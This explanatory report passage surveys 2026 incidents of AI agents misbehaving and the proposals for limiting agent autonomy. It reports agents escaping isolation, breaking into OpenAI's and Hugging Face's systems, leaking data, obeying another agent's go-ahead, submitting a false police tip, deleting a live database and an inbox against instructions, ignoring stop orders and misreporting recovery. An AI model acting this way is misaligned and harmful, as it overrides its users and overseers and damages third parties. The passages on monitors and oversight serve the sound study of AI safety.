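OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents, because its existing tests had missed these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions, having found that its models got worse at this over long runs. It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

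To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged that those they missed were of low severity. In one missed case, the model ran a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. Both count as minor partly because they failed. The test is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI doesn't give a catch rate and acknowledges that a replayed run may not repeat the original action.

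OpenAI then restored limited access. After several weeks, it had seen no serious attempts to get around the new safeguards, but it was still adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 19 July 2026, the day before OpenAI published that account, one of its security alerts exposed a much more serious case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests. Instead, they communicated with one another without permission, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained private data there and copied some of it to a public page. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services,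 which OpenAI did not name.

People had several chances to stop it earlier. The first unauthorised message between agents dates from 12 May, during training. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. Their repairs happened to remove the agents' channel of communication, and the tests resumed. Like a rollback that restores a faulty plan, the repairs left the agents with the same reasons to build a channel, and by 8 July they had built another. They broke into Hugging Face's systems a few days later. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's own alert came three days after that, 68 days after the first message.

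Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they reasoned. Many continued for days after finding an answer because they wrongly believed the scoring program would require more.

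Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One paused because its instructions did not cover attacking a real company, but it resumed when another agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part.

OpenAI had also left out safeguards it uses elsewhere. In a later test, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions. OpenAI estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. However, it did not run those monitors on these tests.

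According to Fortune, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now trains models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is impossible. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### A false police tip

Anthropic published its own list of incidents on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups them into four kinds: running commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching restricted data, and getting round the limits of a web-browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in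 which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

The best-known case seems to have involved no restriction. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude left the name and contact fields blank and wrote that it had seen someone who matched the description.

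The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, describes their anger at the delay in detecting and reporting it. Had the tip reached a detective, the detective might have spent weeks pursuing it before Anthropic could withdraw it.

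Telling an agent to carry out tasks on random live websites gives it a great deal of discretion, and in this case nobody seems to have checked the results promptly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic has since removed live web access from all its internal tests.

### A deleted database and a deleted inbox

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, posted daily updates on X about building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing, but around the ninth day it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin questioned it, but told him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered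 the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That change addresses the cause better than a firmer instruction would have, because the agent already had a clear one. The case is also a reason to test recovery independently, since a user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still available.

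In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described a similar loss in a post on X. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest emails to delete or archive and to wait for approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered context compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting messages and ignored the orders to stop that Yue sent by phone, until Yue ran to the computer and stopped it.

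Yue's explanation fits the experiments on forgotten limits, in which agents deleted emails after a summary left out the same kind of instruction. The successful trial on the small inbox was falsely reassuring because it was too short for the harness to compact the context. A principal testing an agent before a long job needs at least one trial long enough to trigger compaction.

### Which failures needed a long run

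A simple way to judge whether a run's length caused a failure is to ask whether stopping the agent after its first few actions would have prevented it. The answer varies a good deal between cases, as does how quickly anyone noticed the failure.

| Case | Length of the run | Who noticed, and when | What could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun agents discarding each other's work | 11 days, with frequent human input | Sumner, early in the full run | Nearly everything, by redoing a few minutes of work |
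| OpenAI model's public submission | At least an hour | OpenAI, soon afterwards | The post, but not what others had learned from it |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Days | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 19 July | Access to the systems, but not the disclosure of data |
| False police tip | Unpublished, but the harm took one form | Anthropic, which told police after 81 days | The tip, if nobody had acted on it |
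| Replit database | About nine days into a project | Lemkin, soon afterwards | The deletion, by rollback |
| OpenClaw inbox | Long enough to trigger compaction | Yue, while it was happening | Messages that the mail service still kept |

Length contributed to both OpenAI cases and to the inbox deletion. The public submission took an hour of trying, the Hugging Face intrusion grew over days, and Yue's agent followed its instruction until compaction removed that instruction from its context. Length is still hard to separate from ability. OpenAI's long-running model kept trying for longer than its predecessors, but it was also better at getting past the limits, and a weaker model given the same hour might have achieved nothing.

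The police tip and the deletion in Lemkin's database each took only one bad decision, which an agent could have made in the first minute of a short task. The early trouble with Bun came from running many agents in one folder, which is unrelated to how long they run. A limit on running time would have done little to prevent any of these problems.

Withholding a permission, such as access to the live database, stops careless steps of this kind, but OpenAI's agents got past limits that software outside the model was supposed to enforce. If an agent might do this, the principal also needs a person or system that watches the whole run and can stop it.

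### What a collection of cases leaves out

Case reports rarely state how many similar runs went well. One exception involves the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of the institute's 43 runs (21%), and that these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had given the model a hacking challenge with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the 21% doesn't apply to agents doing routine work such as sorting invoices.

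Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, or one in 47,000. It missed a fourth case from January, which it found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which makes the rate about one in 120 million.

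Those two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, almost entirely because Anthropic counted more transcripts. In many of the 481 million, Claude had little opportunity to break into anything. A principal needs the rate among runs with similar tools, permissions and length, which neither search provides.

Which cases become public also depends on who wants to publish them. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, describes growing pressure on OpenAI soon after the July incident. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI published six more cases in September and a new process for reporting safety issues internally. These cases included attempts to hide mistakes and fabricate data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A rise in published incidents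 during 2026 may therefore reflect more disclosure as well as more misbehaviour.

Reports of successes are selective too. If Sumner had discarded the Rust branch on the fourth day, there would probably have been no detailed article about it, and other companies have little reason to describe the ports they abandoned. One account of a success therefore doesn't show how often such projects succeed.

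The companies also judge the severity of their own models' actions, and they have commercial reasons both to play down harm and to emphasise how capable the models are. Outsiders provide a partial check. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the alignment problems behind the Hugging Face incident and published their own report. But outside investigators usually start from an incident that someone has already found. The nine runs of Claude Mythos 5 were found because the institute that ran the tests examined them itself. The police in Philadelphia had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing that an AI had written it.

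## Proposals and rules for setting autonomy

Each of these runs began with someone deciding how much the agent could do alone, often in a sentence or two. Researchers, engineers, AI companies and governments have proposed more careful ways to decide. The proposals differ mainly on what the agent's freedom should depend on.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades agents by what the user does while the agent works. Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate the levels with a single agent that has the same model and tools at each level and is always asked for a report on generative AI use in the United States.

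| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps when called on |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the work, asking the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only to get past an obstacle or to have a consequential action approved |
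| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user can only read the log or switch it off |

The same model can be used at different levels, so a company that installs a better one doesn't have to give it more freedom. The company may choose not to because it needs a person to answer for the result or wants its staff to learn the work. Feng and colleagues see a case for level 5 only in closed environments where mistakes can't affect the outside world, or on work so complex that people's input makes the result worse.

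They suggest that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate whenever they add a tool or move the agent to a new environment. Their test for assigning a level is less convincing. The user gives more help each round until the agent reaches a target success rate, and the level depends on how much help that took. An agent with a more capable model would need less help and so get a higher level, even if its design were otherwise unchanged. The test therefore confuses autonomy with capability, which the levels were meant to keep separate.

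The levels also don't specify the operating horizon, so a level 4 agent might work for ten minutes or four days between approvals. The agent also has to recognise which actions need approval, and Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem. They point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval for a risky task may be about as dangerous as one that needs none. The finding that testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands supports that point.

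### Can someone check it, and can someone undo it?

Practitioners often start from the task instead. PostHog's *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a newsletter from a software vendor, bases an agent's freedom on whether its work is easy to check and whether its mistakes are cheap to undo. Here is the rule applied to four tasks:

| Task | Easy to check? | Cheap to undo? | What the agent may do |
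|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the outside components of a well-tested program | Yes | Yes | Work alone |
| Paying 200 invoices that should match purchase orders | Yes | No | Prepare the payments, with a final check before any money moves |
| Rewriting a draft manual to make it clearer | No | Yes | Write drafts for a person to judge |
| Negotiating a legal settlement with a customer | No | No | Assist a person who does the work |

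The rule also suggests that changing the work can give an agent more freedom. When a PostHog engineer had agents rewrite the program that handles all the company's database queries, he barely read the code because a machine could check it. The company ran the new version alongside the old one before switching over in stages. Another engineer, who had to change an assumption built into every customer's settings, did the risky core by hand and gave agents the repetitive parts.

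However, unlike the formula for approval gates, the rule leaves out the size of the loss. PostHog also goes too far in saying that the answer has nothing to do with the model. A better model makes fewer mistakes, which reduces the value of a gate. It may also be better at getting past limits, as OpenAI's long-running model was, so a sandbox that worked for its predecessor may not contain it.

Task length isn't part of the rule either, but it can change the answers to both questions. If an agent spends three days reorganising a shared folder, for example, restoring the old arrangement may destroy work that colleagues have saved in the meantime. Longer tasks are also harder to check, unless a program does the checking. A principal who classifies a long task at the start should therefore ask both questions again at each review.

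Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, also asks how quickly anyone would find out that the agent was wrong. In the folder example, an error that someone notices within the hour is easy to undo.

### The case for a ceiling

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that some freedoms should be off limits however well an agent performs. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. Level 5 above depends instead on whether a user is involved.

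Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and research, and sorted the promised benefits and the risks by the values at stake, such as safety, privacy and accuracy. They argue that more autonomy can make an agent more helpful but also magnifies most of the risks. The last step, letting an agent write its own functions, also weakens the means of controlling those risks. When developers write the functions, they can block dangerous ones, such as contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own can cause breaches they didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would justify this step. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

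The best reply is that coding agents are useful because they write and run new code, as the Bun port showed. The argument therefore depends on the words "beyond predefined constraints". If the ceiling forbids only agents that can escape their limits, it allows a contained coding agent and is much easier to defend. It is also harder to apply, because a developer may not know whether the limits will hold. OpenAI, for example, believed it had isolated the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

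Another objection is that human control helps only if the human has something to contribute. The people who caught the false missile alarm had independent evidence, whereas someone approving an agent's command may have only the command itself to go on. This is a good argument against relying on routine approvals, but a weak one against keeping the power to stop an agent, which has little downside when nobody uses it. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control even over an AI with general human-level abilities.

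### The case for widening freedom as evidence accumulates

Osmani would instead start an agent with little freedom and add more as its results justify it. Before each run, the principal writes a contract that sets the goal, scope, permitted tools, stopping condition, and limits on time, money and repetition. It also says whom to contact about problems and what evidence, independent of the agent's own report, will show success. Afterwards, the principal records how much work needed redoing and how many defects got through. This is a way to find a deployment overhang without assuming that one exists.

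In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call a similar idea graduated authority. An agent with a poor record works under spending caps and compulsory oversight, while one with a good record works with little intervention. An agent loses its permissions at once if its reputation score drops suddenly or it behaves suspiciously. They warn that an agent could improve its score by taking only easy jobs. Suppose an agent sorts 990 files correctly and makes ten payments, four of them wrong. Its overall success rate is 99.6% even though it gets 40% of payments wrong, so each kind of work needs a separate record.

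Even an accurate record is poor evidence about rare disasters. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a ruinous mistake in fewer than one run in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 comparable runs without one. At ten runs a day, that takes 300 days, and by then the model has probably changed. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list GPT-5.4 Thinking in March and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. A record of short runs may also be misleading about longer ones, as Summer Yue's trial on a small inbox was.

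A company can get some of this evidence safely by having the agent propose irreversible actions without carrying them out. For example, an agent could draft refunds for a month while staff continued to issue them, and the company could compare the drafts with what staff issued. This would measure the agent's ordinary mistakes, but not how it would respond to attempts to deceive it once it controlled the money. The case for relying on evidence is therefore strongest where the company could tolerate a failure. Elsewhere, the company still has to cap the agent's spending or withhold permission.

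### Who answers for a chain of agents

The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues comes closer than the others to linking an agent's freedom to both the length and the reversibility of its task. For long-running tasks, they recommend monitoring the process as well as the result. They would let an agent have standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse, but in high-stakes areas they would grant access only for the duration of the task, after human approval if necessary. If a reversible task fails, the system can automatically reassign it to another agent, but if an irreversible, critical task fails, the system should stop the work or bring in a person.

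Most of the proposal concerns agents that hire other agents. Suppose a person asks an assistant to organise a conference, and the assistant hires a travel agent, which hires a payment agent. Each agent can pass on only the authority the next one needs, so the payment agent might be able to pay one hotel but not read the guests' emails. Each is also responsible for all the work it was given, including work it passed on. The assistant can't watch the payment agent directly, so it relies on signed reports from the travel agent and checks that the travel agent is monitoring the payment agent properly.

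Responsibility can still disappear in a long chain of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. Because an agent has no money of its own, accepting liability means little unless a company, a deposit or an insurer can pay for the damage. Stopping to ask for renewed authority is easier to implement and would also suit a single agent on a long job.

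They also warn against putting people in the chain merely to take the blame, as happens to a reviewer with hundreds of requests and no time to read them. The proposal hasn't yet been tested in practice, and one part conflicts with another. They call for a steeper "authority gradient", or difference in standing, on irreversible tasks, but they also note that a steep gradient can discourage a junior from raising concerns. On an irreversible task, the principal most needs to hear the agent's concerns.

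### OpenAI's agreed scope

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that vague instructions give agents more discretion, and asks whether agents use it as people expect. OpenAI tries to settle those expectations in advance in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The company added rules for agents in September 2025, and they appear in that October's version (OpenAI, 2025).

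An agent must work within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, how much time, money and access to data it may use, and when it must pause. OpenAI suggests recording the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost in a form that software can enforce. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour time limit before booking anything. The agent may not exceed the scope even when that seems best for the user. It also needs explicit authorisation for high-risk activities such as acquiring resources or starting other agents, which must keep to the same scope and obey any order to stop.

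The rule for time limits is "Every scope must include a shutdown timer". When the timer runs out, the agent has to stop until the user confirms a new scope. This protects against a forgotten agent that keeps running, but not against a fast mistake, since the London agent could spend all $4,000 in its first five minutes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* offers a similar combination of limits.

 The 2026 paper describes a digital credential that lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which its authority expires.

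To limit side effects, the agent should choose the least disruptive approach and, where possible, one that is easy to reverse. OpenAI prefers actions the agent can reverse itself to those the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, the agent should consider making a backup, trying a dry run, and recording what it did and how to undo it, in case someone stops it midway. If asked to clean up an inbox, it should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them, and show the user a list before unsubscribing from anything.

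The agent should also treat its actions as real, even if it is probably in a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. This exception would have applied in the four cases where Claude broke into real systems during tests, because Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation.

OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec, so the most dependable parts are those that software can enforce, such as the budget, the timer and the list of tools.

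OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update also adds guidance on oversight and agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. An agent working alone needs the most help in hard cases, but Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in those cases.

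### Official rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The article does not cover most coding and office agents. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output and bring it to a halt "in a safe state".

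Article 14 doesn't mention task length, although "level of autonomy" could reasonably cover how long a system runs without human input. It lets overseers reverse an output, but it doesn't require stricter oversight where reversal is impossible. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The text in force gives the date that applies to a particular system.

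Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary but more specific. It lists the reversibility of an agent's actions as one risk factor and recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data. Of the official texts, it is the closest to the approval gates discussed earlier. Neither Singapore nor the EU sets a maximum running time or an interval between reviews.

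Britain's proposal is at a much earlier stage, and other governments have not yet agreed to anything. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its announced themes are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None refers to task length or reversibility.

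### Driving a car and governing a society

Five days before Burnham's announcement, Axios reported a dispute among AI leaders about handing decisions to superintelligent AI. According to Axios, some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over such decisions and think that in many cases it should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about leaving life-critical decisions to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued publicly for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

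Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and one that governs society, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is sound, but much of the public argument blurs it. A passenger in a self-driving car trusts it with their life, but they chose the destination, the journey ends, and other people can take the car off the road if it proves dangerous. An AI that governed a society would make decisions for people who had never delegated anything to it, and it might control the institutions that could otherwise withdraw its authority. Anthropic's constitution makes a similar distinction.

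The two can still overlap. A bank might ask an agent to assess one loan application, a bounded task that a person can review. If most banks use similar agents and their staff approve nearly every recommendation, the agents largely decide who can borrow, although nobody chose to give them that power. Checking whether each decision is reversible wouldn't reveal this, because every refusal can be reversed on appeal.
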